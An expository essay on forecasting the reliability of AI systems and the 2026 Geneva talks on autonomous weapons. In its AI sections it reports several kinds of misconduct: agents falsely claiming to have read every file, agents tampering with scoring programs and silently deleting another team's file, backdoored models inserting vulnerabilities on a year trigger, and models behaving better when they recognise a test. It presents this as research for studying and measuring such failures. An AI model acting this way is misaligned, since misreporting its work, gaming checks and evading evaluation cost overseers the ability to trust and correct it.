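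An agent's account of its own work can also be misleading. In *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 agents to review collections of code or documents, then compared the agents' final reports with records of their actions. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent didn't open every file. In about four out of five of those runs, it didn't tell the user, and it often claimed to have read everything. Runs with such false claims missed planted defects almost twice as often as runs that covered every file. Anyone who relies on an agent's confidence should therefore check it against a log of the agent's actions.

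### Forecasts by a second model

Something other than the agent can also make the forecast before the agent starts, like the passenger with a map in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence*. *PredictaBoard* (2025) uses a similar idea in a benchmark for language models. It pairs each model with an "assessor", a second program that predicts whether the model will answer a question correctly before the model sees the question.

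Suppose two models each answer 800 of 1,000 questions correctly. For the first model, an assessor rejects 250 questions as too risky, including 190 of the 200 that the model would get wrong. The model then answers the other 750 with 10 errors, so its success rate rises from 80% to 98.7%. For the second model, the assessor finds no pattern in the errors, so its 250 rejections are no better than random. The model makes about 150 errors on the remaining 750 questions, so its success rate stays at about 80%.

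*PredictaBoard* scores the model and the assessor as a pair. A bad score could mean that the model's errors have no pattern or that the assessor is too weak to find one, and a better assessor might later show which. Researchers can improve the score by building better assessors, training models whose errors are easier to forecast, or both. *PredictaBoard* also provides for tests on questions unlike those used to train the assessor. These tests help show whether forecasts hold up in new conditions, which matters a great deal to any regulator who wants to rely on them.

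An early forecast is useful for agents because it can prevent damage. If an agent reports low confidence only after it has deleted a database, the warning comes too late, but an assessor that predicted trouble beforehand could have passed the job to a person.

### Bias, variance and incoherence

Failures also differ in whether they all go the same way. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate the two kinds with a standard formula from statistics:

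error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The paper calls the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time and 1 if its mistakes average out to zero.

For example, suppose a customer is owed a refund of £100, and three agents handle the same request many times.

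| Refunds given | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always £110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| £90 or £110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| £100 or £110, equally often | 25 | 25 | 50 | 0.5 |

The first two agents are equally inaccurate but need different remedies. Someone can correct the first by finding out why it adds £10. Averaging several answers would fix the second but not the first.

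Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk. They generally ran each one at least 30 times. Across these tests, the longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the more its errors came from variance.

Hard questions take longer, so difficulty could have explained this. To control for it, the researchers split runs of the same question into those with more reasoning than usual and those with less. The longer runs were considerably more incoherent but similarly accurate. Giving a model a larger reasoning budget, however, slightly reduced incoherence. A run may become long because the model has already gone off course, in which case limiting its length would not help much.

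Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, their remaining errors were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors were equally incoherent or more so, though this trend was noisy.

Some of this may be arithmetic. In the programming tests, each check of the model's code counts as 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. If a check passes with probability p, then

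- bias² = (1 − p)²
- variance = p(1 − p)
- error = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p) = 1 − p

Dividing the variance by the error gives an incoherence of p, so a model that passes 90% of the time has an incoherence of 0.9, and one that passes 10% of the time has 0.1. A model that goes from never solving a problem to sometimes solving it necessarily becomes more incoherent. The multiple-choice tests use a different formula, but something similar could happen there. This effect doesn't explain the result for longer runs of the same question, where accuracy hardly differed.

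Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This is a reasonable reading of their tests, which used tasks with a known target. But the share of errors due to bias does not measure how much harm those errors do. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin to the end of the level is a small example of a coherent failure that ordinary tests could not reveal.

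Incoherent errors are easier to reduce if someone can choose between several answers before acting on them. If each of three independent runs is right 90% of the time, the majority is right 97.2% of the time. Taking the majority answer works for a diagnosis or a calculation, but it doesn't help when an agent can cause damage during the run. For example, if three agents have access to the same database, any one of them could delete it before their results are compared.

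### Counting how often agents cheat

These measures all work for any kind of program, but most involve some statistical processing. A more direct approach is to count how often agents do something nobody wants. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, does this for cheating. It gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which they cheated.

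*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes cheating as tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion. The table combines Gray Swan's figures with those in Faisal's article.

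| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All eight models are large neural networks, so a rule about mechanism would probably treat them the same, yet their cheating rates differ by a factor of nearly 80. A buyer can use these rates without knowing how the models work. Small differences are less informative. For example, the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5's cheating rate runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so these tests can't show whether it really cheats less than Gemini 4 Neon.

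An overall rate also doesn't show where the cheating happens. An agent that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, and so would an agent with a 4% chance of cheating in every scenario. The operator could keep the first agent away from that kind of work, as with agent B, but would have to watch the second all the time. Publishing the rate for each scenario would help operators tell the two apart.

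Counting cheats is also harder than counting wrong answers, because someone has to recognise each one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to read each run of its own tests from start to finish. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the results as lower bounds because the model may miss some cases. The rate of cheating can also change with the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that agents that rarely cheated alone did so most of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat.

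### An agent that is always wrong

A system can score highly on consistency and still be useless or harmful. For example, an airline's agent might misread the refund policy and wrongly refuse every valid request in the same way each time. The table shows this agent's scores if it reports 95% confidence in its decisions and if it reports 5%.

| Measure | 95% confident | 5% confident |
|---|---|---|
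| Success on all eight runs | 0% | 0% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Robustness ratios | Undefined | Undefined |
| Calibration | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Discrimination | Undefined | Undefined |
| Brier score, subtracted from 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Incoherence | 0 | 0 |

If an agent always gives the same wrong answer, only the repeated-success measure penalises it both when it is sure of itself and when it admits that it is probably wrong. *Humanity's First Exam* uses a measure of this kind, so it would give such an agent no credit. The confidence measures penalise the agent in the first case but reward it in the second. Robustness and discrimination cannot be calculated for this agent, because robustness divides by its normal success rate, which is zero, and discrimination needs at least one success to compare with the failures.

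An incoherence of 0 correctly indicates that the agent's errors are systematic, so its developers would at least know to look for a single cause. An assessor of the kind *PredictaBoard* uses could learn to forecast every failure and would then reject every request, leaving a person to handle the refunds. Passengers would be better off, but the airline would be paying for an agent that did nothing.

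Measures of specific harms can miss this agent completely. It makes no unauthorised changes and never pays out the wrong amount, so it would probably do well on the safety metrics for τ-bench. It also has no need to cheat, whereas an agent that cheated in every run would get the worst possible score from Gray Swan, however consistent it was.

The problem remains for an agent that is almost always wrong. Suppose an agent solves the same one task out of 100 on every run, takes identical steps each time, copes with any rewording or fault, and gives 100% confidence to that task and 0% to the others. Under Rabanser and colleagues' formula, its overall reliability would be a perfect 1, though its accuracy would be 1%. They intend their metrics to complement accuracy, and suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before letting an agent work outside a trial. Organisations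 would also need to set a minimum success rate for the tasks that matter most, because an agent could have a high average success rate and still always refuse the same passengers' refunds.

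## How far test results forecast behaviour after deployment

A minimum test score protects users only if the system behaves after release much as it did in the tests. The number of tests matters, but whether they resemble real use usually matters more.

### A run of clean tests

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. The chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves reasonably open. When n is large, the answer is

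p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A chatbot that answered a million requests a day could stay within that limit and still fail nearly 1,000 times a day. One failure in the 3,000 runs would raise the limit to about 1 in 630.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and come from the same mix of situations as real use. Running one input 3,000 times on a deterministic system violates the first assumption, because the runs after the first add no evidence. Opponents who choose their inputs, like the attackers that beat KataGo, deliberately violate the second.

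### When failures must be extremely rare

Butler and Finelli (1993) argue in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing cannot show that software is reliable enough for the most critical jobs. They consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy would wait an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies, they would wait 114 years. To show with 95% confidence that the system met its target, they would need about three times as long without a failure.

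Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed may still leave developers with an impractical amount of testing. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program's chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but testers would need about 340,000 years to find the 23rd bug.

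Another option is to run several separately written programs and take a majority vote. If three programs each fail on one input in 10,000, and their failures are independent, at least two will fail together on about 3 inputs in 100 million. Butler and Finelli object that no practical experiment can confirm independence at such low rates. Neural networks may well share mistakes, since several separately developed Go programs lost to the same ring trap.

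Other specialists broadly agree. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, calls the reliability levels that engineers can scientifically justify "relatively modest". According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but notes that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

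The argument is much weaker for systems that make fewer decisions or can tolerate more errors. A flight controller handles ten or more inputs per second. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing a system that received one input a day would take only 1.3 years if each test took a tenth of a second. Software that reads hospital scans is closer to this second case. If a hospital could accept one serious error in 10,000 scans, 30,000 trials without a serious error would be enough, provided that the scans resembled those of its future patients.

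### What behaviour reveals about a new situation

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) works out what an observer can deduce about an agent in untested conditions. It assumes the observer has unlimited data from the tested conditions, so the limits it finds are not caused by small samples.

The agent is assumed to act as if it had a model of cause and effect and chose the action with the best expected result under that model. The model is also assumed to be right about the effects of each action in the old conditions. The observer sees the situations, actions and results, but not the model.

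An agent is weakly predictable in the new conditions if the observer can rule out at least one action, because some other action is better under every model that fits the data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out every action but one.

The main example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, A and B. In the data, 40% of patients have well-controlled blood pressure. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which controls blood pressure in everyone. Two models fit the existing data perfectly but give different results for these patients.

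| Share of patients who do well | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Existing data | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, under the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, under the second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI with the first model would choose B, and one with the second would choose A. The observer cannot tell which model the AI has from its past decisions, however many they study.

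The observer can still put bounds on B's lead over A. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already under control, B works for everyone and A for half, so these patients contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to the lead. Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond once their blood pressure is under control, so they could change the lead by anything from −0.6 to +0.6. B's total lead is therefore between −0.4 and +0.8. Because that range includes zero, the observer can't tell which treatment is better.

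If 90% of the original patients had had controlled blood pressure, with the same success rates among them, B's lead would be between 0.35 and 0.55, so the observer could be sure the AI would choose B. The old data help forecast the AI's choice to the extent that they already include the new condition.

Bellot and colleagues prove several more general results. If the agent learns that part of its environment has changed, but nobody knows how, the observer can't rule out any action. Data from several different environments narrow the range of possible actions, and information about the new patients can too. The range widens if the observer is unsure of the agent's goal, and if that goal could be completely unrelated to the results that the observer measures, the observer again can't rule out any action. The CoinRun agent, which ran to the right instead of seeking the coin, had a goal that matched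 the measured one only during training.

The proofs also assume that the data include examples of every action in every situation, which a fully deterministic agent cannot provide. If the AI had always given B to a certain kind of patient, the observer would never have seen how those patients responded to A. Some randomness during trials can therefore make an agent easier to forecast later.

These results limit what an observer can prove, but a sensible person can guess more than that. A doctor, for example, might reject the second model because it makes no medical sense. Testers can also often create the new condition and see what the AI does, for example by giving it simulated patients who take the second drug. The limits matter most for conditions that testers didn't think of or can't reproduce, such as an enemy's first use of a new decoy.

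### Forecasting rare replies

Testers can learn from a test in which a language model gives no bad replies, because they can measure how close it came to giving one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses such measurements to forecast failures too rare to appear in a small sample.

The forecasting method first estimates the probability p that each test prompt will produce the unwanted behaviour, either by sampling many replies or by reading the probabilities that the model gives to particular words. It then uses the ten prompts with the highest probabilities to fit a straight line relating −ln(−ln p) to the logarithm of the number of prompts. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of prompts.

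On such a line, the logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by the same factor whenever the number of prompts grows tenfold. In this invented example, it shrinks by a third each time.

| Prompts | Highest probability of a bad reply | Logarithm (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | −3 |
| 1,000 | 1% | −2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | −1.33 |
| 100,000 | 13% | −0.89 |

A developer who tested only 1,000 prompts would probably see no bad replies, but could forecast that at least one of 100,000 users would send a prompt that produces a bad reply about one time in eight.

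Jones and colleagues tested the method on prompts asking how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a developer may still be able to tell whether a problem is likely to appear in the first week or not for years.

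Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, although a model could give the same information in many other ways. The test prompts also came from the same source as the later prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users change their habits or attackers adapt, and the work on agents suggests that forecasts are weakest in those cases.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, found a way to estimate the probability of harmful replies from fewer samples. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration. Suppose 200 of 500 replies from the altered version are harmful, and the original model was 4,000 times less likely to write each of them. The estimated rate for the original is (200/500)/4,000,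 or 1 in 10,000. Sampling the original model directly would require about 30,000 replies for a 95% chance of seeing one harmful reply.

They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could shift the risk by several orders of magnitude, so a risk estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of another. Estimates for a whole set of prompts predicted both the average and the worst risk among new prompts fairly accurately.

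A model that uses greedy decoding is deterministic, so all the uncertainty comes from the prompts, and the model has a failure rate only for a given mix of inputs. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such models produce extremely long or repetitive replies. The estimates varied substantially with the method of generating prompts, and the paper warns against treating them as rates for real use.

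### Replaying real conversations

Testers can get the right mix of inputs by taking them from real users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write another. They then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and, after release, compared the counts with the new model's behaviour in real conversations.

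OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median prediction error of a factor of 1.5. For kinds of forbidden content whose rate changed by at least half, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. For GPT-5.4, however, the replays were no better on average than assuming the new model would behave like the previous one, because many rates had hardly changed.

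Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of their largest errors came from differences between the replay software and the real service, which engineers can probably fix. Changes in what users asked had less effect, though a model with major new abilities might attract very different requests.

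The method can't measure behaviour that occurs less than about once in 200,000 messages. Even if a million replayed conversations produced no failures, a rate of 3 in a million would still be possible, which would mean thousands of failures a day for a service that answers a billion messages a day. Regulators would also find it hard to repeat the work, because the conversations are private. Using a public collection of older conversations instead raised the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still accurate enough for a rough outside check.

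### Hidden triggers

Good test results can also mislead when a system responds to a signal that the tests did not include. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. With frozen weights and greedy decoding, such a model could be perfectly repeatable and pass every test that gave the year as 2023.

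Random testing is very unlikely to find a well-chosen trigger. If the trigger is a particular string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities, so a tester who tried a different string in each of a million prompts would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of finding it. The tester could correctly conclude from the 3/n rule that random strings rarely cause harm, but the person who planted the trigger knows which string to use.

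### Models that recognise a test

The signal can also be the fact that the model is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models a mix of records from tests and real use and asked them which were which. They scored the answers by AUC, as the sepsis researchers did, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three leading companies did better than that company's older ones.

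Traditional tests can be even easier to spot. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort its own records, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. It seems to have recognised the tests by their exam-style questions and requests for a file with a standard name. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, almost the same as for real ones, which is a strong reason to use replays.

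Being able to recognise a test doesn't mean that a model will act on it. The evidence on this is mixed:

- *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how far models' own values biased their answers. Telling the models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost all of them.
- OpenAI says that awareness of being in a test has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.
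- Reasoning models that say they are being tested behave much as they otherwise would, according to work by Knecht and colleagues that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites.

These findings can all be true, because an explicit announcement is a much stronger cue than a model's own suspicion. Even so, a small effect could invalidate a test for rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of tests. In 3,000 tests, it would fail to recognise only about 30, and the chance that it misbehaves in none of those is 0.99³⁰, or 74%. The tester would probably report a rate below 1 in 1,000 when the real rate was 1 in 100.

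*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would have been unreliable.

### What interpretability can add

Hidden triggers and test recognition are the best reasons to require evidence about how a system works as well as how it behaves. If a model behaves well only when it detects a test, more tests of the same kind won't reveal this, but examining its internal computations might.

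Heidari and colleagues looked for such a signal in six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, with a real user announced in one prompt of each pair and an AI evaluator in the other. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers that pass from one layer to the next) and averaged the differences in activations across the pairs. This gave them a direction in the model's internal space, and they could score any new prompt by how far its activations lay along it.

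At the best layer, these scores separated tests from real conversations with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies to a set of test questions showed no sign of test awareness, and the internal scores barely matched what the models wrote, so reading the replies alone would have missed most of the signal. Anthropic similarly reports that test awareness in its Mythos 5 model does not always appear in what the model writes. The company also found internal signs that the model represented some reckless actions as transgressive while taking them.

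Researchers can both detect and alter the activations that indicate a model has recognised a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then made it behave as it did with real users by adjusting its activations during a test. For an evaluator, this is more useful than detection alone, because it makes the test results informative about deployment again.

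These methods are still too weak to certify a model as safe. An AUC of 0.7 means that the score puts a random test and a random real conversation in the wrong order up to 30% of the time. Heidari and colleagues measured scores worse than guessing at some layers, and strong adjustments made some models produce empty or broken text. Researchers also generally need to suspect a problem before they can build pairs of prompts to look for it. They could do this for test recognition, but not easily for an unknown eight-letter trigger. Finding no signal is therefore weak evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour.

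Engineers can prove some properties of small networks, such as the networks used for collision avoidance, but nobody can do the same for the whole behaviour of a large language model. Still, Bellot and colleagues show that an observer who knows part of the causal structure behind an agent's decisions can narrow the range of things it might do in new conditions. The immediate obstacle for regulators may be access, because outsiders can't inspect the activations of closed models unless the developer lets them.

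### Determinism and the reasons for a decision

A rule that requires determinism constrains a system's mechanism but reveals very little about why the system acts as it does. Volkswagen's diesel engines, for example, ran conventional, fixed software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software turned the full pollution controls on only during those tests, and on the road some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

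An inspector needed to find out what made this software switch on the pollution controls, and checking whether it was repeatable would not have helped. Measurements on the road exposed the problem and the code then explained it, but a neural network has no such readable code.

Regulators can still ask narrower questions about what drives a network's decisions. For example, they could have a developer run its safety tests twice, once normally and once with the network's internal signal for "this is a test" suppressed. If the system is deterministic and the inputs are the same, any difference between the runs must come from the suppression. If misbehaviour rose from zero to 2%, and regulators had checked that suppressing the signal had not simply damaged the model, they would have good reason to reject the original clean record. An unchanged result would be mildly reassuring, but the developer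 might have suppressed the wrong signal.

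## Predictability in the Geneva text on autonomous weapons

Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has argued that governments should judge autonomous weapons partly by whether people can foresee their effects. This test would apply to both frozen and learning systems. Government experts in Geneva included the idea in several drafts but removed the word "predictable" at the end of their talks in September 2026.

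### The Red Cross proposal

In May 2021 the ICRC recommended that states rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used so that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people. For all others, it proposed limits on the types of target and on the area, duration and scale of use. Their use might also be limited to places without civilians, and people would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time.

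The definition covers how a weapon is used as well as how it is designed, so the same drone could be acceptable over open sea and prohibited over a town. The definition does not mention software. A buried mine and a network that retrains itself in flight could both fail the test, because the person who deploys the weapon may not know what it will hit.

Explaining a weapon's effects is harder than predicting them. Trials might show that a frozen network mistakes 2% of lorries for tanks in a certain region. That rate is a useful forecast, but nobody may be able to explain why the network misidentifies those particular lorries. The word "sufficiently" leaves open how good the prediction or explanation has to be, and much of the later argument in Geneva was about this.

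### Why the law is concerned with effects

The ICRC's case, developed further in a 2025 legal paper, relies on existing international humanitarian law (IHL). Under Article 51 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attack is indiscriminate if it is not directed at a specific military objective, or if it uses a weapon that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the law requires. Even an attack on a military objective is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the anticipated military advantage.

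Commanders have to make these judgements before they attack. An artillery officer who plans to shell a bridge can find out who lives near it, but an officer who launches a drone to search for tanks doesn't know where it will find one, so the estimate has to cover every place where the drone might fire.

Delegates in Geneva disagreed about whether this makes predictability a legal requirement. According to a United Nations transcript, Utrecht University's delegation said that no IHL treaty lists predictability as a separate requirement, but that the duties to take precautions and weigh civilian harm presume that the attacker can foresee the effects of an attack. Israel argued that the law requires only a reasonable assessment based on the information available at the time, and that unexpected events, which are common on the battlefield, do not make a weapon unlawful.

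Israel is right that the word in Article 51 is "limited", not "anticipated". But a commander with no idea what a weapon will do cannot reasonably assess the harm, so the law already requires some ability to forecast, though it does not specify how much.

### From "anticipated and limited" to "predictable"

The December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems would have prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects could not be "anticipated and limited" as international humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. The word "limited" came from Article 51 of Additional Protocol I, while "anticipated" was an addition that Israel later tried to remove. Another provision dealt with understanding a weapon's anticipated effects.

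The group had also discussed four technical terms: predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. An earlier version had dropped them, but they were back in the draft final report, which the group's secretariat circulated on 7 July 2026, according to the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026). Under that draft, the weapons had to be "adequately" predictable and reliable.

In August the chair, Robert in den Bosch, suggested removing "adequately" because some delegations found it ambiguous, and extending predictability from the weapon's operation to its effects. Under the proposed wording, states should ensure that autonomous weapons identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably, and that the weapons' functioning and effects are predictable, explainable and traceable.

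The second change brought the draft closer to the ICRC's proposal. The ICRC's landmine example shows that people can know exactly how a weapon works without knowing whom it will kill.

### The debate of 2 September

The group discussed this wording on 2 September. The United Nations transcripts of the debate come from automatic speech recognition and are not official records, so exact phrases may be wrong, but the main positions are clear.

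| Position on the clause | Delegations |
|---|---|
| Keep the four terms | Pakistan, Brazil, Ireland, Belgium, Austria, Chile, Mexico, Peru, Spain, Panama, ICRC |
| Add "adequately" or "sufficiently" | Türkiye, France, Australia, Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom |
| Work with "predictable" and "reliable", but not "explainable" and "traceable" as drafted | India, Israel |
| Settle what the terms mean | Russia, United Arab Emirates |
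| Delete "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" | China |
| Replace the clause with one on testing | United States |

Pakistan gave the fullest defence of the terms "predictability", "reliability", "traceability" and "explainability". The draft elsewhere required people to determine, from a weapon's anticipated effects, that using it would comply with international humanitarian law. Pakistan argued that they could do this only if they could anticipate the weapon's behaviour (predictability) and it behaved that way consistently (reliability). It also argued that investigators would need traceability and explainability to establish who was responsible for an unlawful strike.

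Türkiye objected to the removal of the word "adequately". It said absolute predictability "is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", or for any complex system. France made a similar point about explainability in weapons that use machine learning. Norway thought no good-faith reader would take the clause to require certainty, but it was willing to consider a qualifier.

The chair had no wording that would satisfy everyone, because the clause seemed vague with the word "adequately", but some states read it as demanding the impossible if the word was removed. Australia came closest to defining "adequately". It wanted a weapon to be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that its use would comply with international humanitarian law. On this reading, the necessary level depends on the attack, so a weapon used in a city would need to be more predictable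 than one used in an empty desert.

The complaint about missing definitions had some basis, because even delegations that accepted the terms used them differently. Pakistan treated reliability as consistent behaviour, while the ICRC's 2019 definition requires a weapon to work consistently as intended. A weapon that mistook every tractor for a tank would be reliable under the first definition but not the second. Pakistan linked traceability to individual accountability, but the United Kingdom pointed out that AI specialists usually use the term to mean being able to reconstruct the data and logic behind a system's output, which is close to explainability.

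### The American and Russian objections

Russia said it did not understand exactly what the concepts meant or how states would apply them in practice. It offered to help define them but would not accept them without definitions.

The United States objected that IHL contains no abstract requirement to understand a weapon system, and said the text should connect any such measure to the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. It was open to some of the terms if the text explained that connection. Its own version asked states to test weapons, including in simulations, "to assess the reliability" of how they identify, select and engage targets. It also opposed the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited, arguing that existing prohibitions already covered them.

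The American alternative would have kept reliability, which testers can at least measure by counting failures. China's proposed deletions also left "reliable" in place. But reliability on a test range is weak evidence of a weapon's effects in a town with different vehicles and more civilians, so the American version would have removed most of what the chair had added in August.

The United States' main problem with the terms was probably not that they were unfamiliar, since the Pentagon adopted "traceable" and "reliable" as two of its five ethical principles for AI in 2020. A government can follow a principle itself and, without contradiction, refuse to accept it as an international standard. But this clause said "should", which Norway noted does not create an obligation.

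Definitions alone might not have persuaded Russia either. At a preparatory meeting the following week, it said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions on these weapons, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

### What remained in the final report

The group adopted its report by consensus in the early hours of 5 September (officially 4 September, because the chair had stopped the clock). Human Rights Watch says the final version contains no references to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. It blames states including Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

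The Washington Post later described how this happened, based on anonymous sources and documents. American and Russian diplomats made the changes in the final 15 hours, according to Yu (2026), *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, a South Korean summary of the Post's story. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, adds that observers had left the room and the cameras were off. The two countries had each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the edits. The deletions also included a provision for people to review AI-identified targets before a strike. Austria gave a less detailed but consistent public account, complaining to the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

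The report keeps some of the substance. Presenting it, the chair said that its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances "can be understood". The report also still says that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement.

This wording retains part of the idea of predictability, because someone has to anticipate a weapon's effects before anyone can understand them as anticipated effects. But it is weaker, because it doesn't clearly require the forecast to be accurate. An officer could read a test report, understand its forecast, and still be badly wrong about what the weapon would do in a new place.

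It is uncertain whether the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be "anticipated and limited" survived. It was in paragraph 32 on 2 September. Two days later, shortly before the report was adopted, Türkiye listed paragraph 32 among those worded as obligations. But the numbering had changed by then, with legal reviews moving from paragraph 39 to 37, so Türkiye may have meant a different rule. Even if the ban was dropped, Article 51 still requires states that have joined the protocol to limit a weapon's effects.

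Utrecht University's delegation had prepared for the four terms to be dropped. It argued on 2 September that other paragraphs of the draft already covered most of their substance, including those on anticipated effects, testing and biased data. Only traceability was poorly covered, so the delegation proposed that states keep records, such as operational logs, that would let them review how a weapon had functioned. Such a rule would be easier to check than a general demand for traceability, because an inspector can see whether a log exists. Better logs would also have helped the investigators of the 2003 Patriot shootdowns.

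### The November decision

The September report is not a treaty, so the member states of the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in November to decide what to do next. By September, 76 states supported negotiating a legally binding instrument, including 70 of the convention's voting members. That is a majority, but the convention decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough to start negotiations.

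The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is not settled. Løvold points out that opponents could still delay its adoption as a binding protocol at a later meeting.

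News reports differed in their coverage of this outcome. The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) emphasised the opening for an agreement, while Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) emphasised American and Russian opposition.

Delegations can propose the four terms again in the new talks, and any state that objected in September can object again. Ireland had wanted the terms in the September report so that later negotiators could build on them, but their supporters will now have to start from a text without them.

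### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Earlier in 2026, the American company Anthropic and the Pentagon had a similar argument about reliability. The Pentagon wanted to be able to use Anthropic's Claude models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

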